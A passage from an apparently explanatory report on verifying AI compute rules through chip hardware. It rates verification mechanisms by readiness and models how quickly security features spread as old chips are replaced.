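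*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that countries could verify rules on AI development in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. It proposes, in part, building narrow-purpose verification devices and installing them in data centres. Devices outside the chip can cover chips already installed, which would remove much of the four-year wait.

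The most ambitious uses of hardware still depend on the least finished technology. Ansari compared the 20 mechanisms with what different kinds of rule require, and this table shows the main results.

| Setting | Mechanisms that fit it well | Readiness in Ansari's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rules within one country | Cloud companies' records, customer identity checks, workload classification, refusal of cloud access | Currently deployable or near-term |
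| An agreement between two rivals | Location checks, attestation, export controls, controls on chipmaking equipment | Ranges from currently deployable to requires R&D |
| A treaty among many countries | Compute meters, proof of training, FlexHEG, off-switches, inspections | Mostly requires R&D, but inspections are currently deployable |

A government that wants cloud companies to report large customers can therefore start now. Governments that want a treaty would have inspections, but not the meters and training proofs from which inspectors would learn the most. Ansari advises lawmakers to fund research on both instead of passing rules that assume they exist. In the meantime, countries could agree on standards for chip registries and customer checks.

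Ansari acknowledges that the ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work. Companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. Some mechanisms may also be harder to build than they look on paper, since nobody had manufactured either FlexHEG or the embedded off-switch when Ansari wrote in April 2026.

### Replacing the old chips

A new security feature spreads faster when the total amount of computing power is growing quickly. Suppose today's chips supply one unit of compute, none of them has the feature, and the total grows *g*-fold each year. After *T* years the total is *gᵀ*. If every new chip has the feature and all the old ones still work, the new chips supply *gᵀ* − 1, so their share is

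*(gᵀ − 1) / gᵀ = 1 − 1/gᵀ*

Epoch AI estimates that sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the installed total will eventually grow at about the same rate, so 2.5 is a reasonable value for *g*. The table also shows what would happen if growth slowed.

| Yearly growth in total compute | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
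|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 33% | 56% | 70% | 80% |
| 2 times | 50% | 75% | 88% | 94% |
| 2.5 times | 60% | 84% | 94% | 97% |

At the recent rate, four years looks like a cautious estimate for the spread of a new feature. But in the formula, that period begins only when every chip on sale has the feature, and manufacturers often keep selling an old generation alongside the new one. In 2026, companies were still seeking licences to sell the H200, a chip from the older Hopper generation.

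The old chips' share shrinks because the total grows. The global stock in January 2026 was equal to about 15 million H100s, enough for about 500 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Three years after the feature arrived, a stock of that size might be only 6% of the total, but it could still do the same amount of work until the chips wore out. Better algorithms would also make it more useful. At the slowest rate in Barnett's range, three years of algorithmic progress would cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 27, so a job that once took 29,000 old chips would take about 1,100.

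Anyone planning a forbidden training run would look for old chips that lack the feature and might pay extra for them, so these buyers would own a disproportionate share of the old chips that remain. Old chips eventually fail or cost too much to power, but a buyer who cannot get new ones has good reason to keep them running.

Software updates can reach some existing chips sooner. TRT World reported that Nvidia was exploring location checks for Hopper and its predecessor, Ampere. But an update helps only if the owner installs it, and a smuggler probably will not.

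Chips from other manufacturers set a more lasting limit on coverage. If a fifth of new computing power came from companies that left the feature out, coverage at the 2.5-fold rate would be 75% after three years and could never exceed 80%. CNAS points out that only a few allied countries would need to cooperate to put the mechanisms in all the most advanced chips. Huawei and other Chinese designers would be outside that group unless China joined an agreement, and developers trying to avoid oversight could use their chips, even if those chips were slower. Power meters and verification devices installed on site could cover them too, but only if inspectors found the data centre and its owner let them in.
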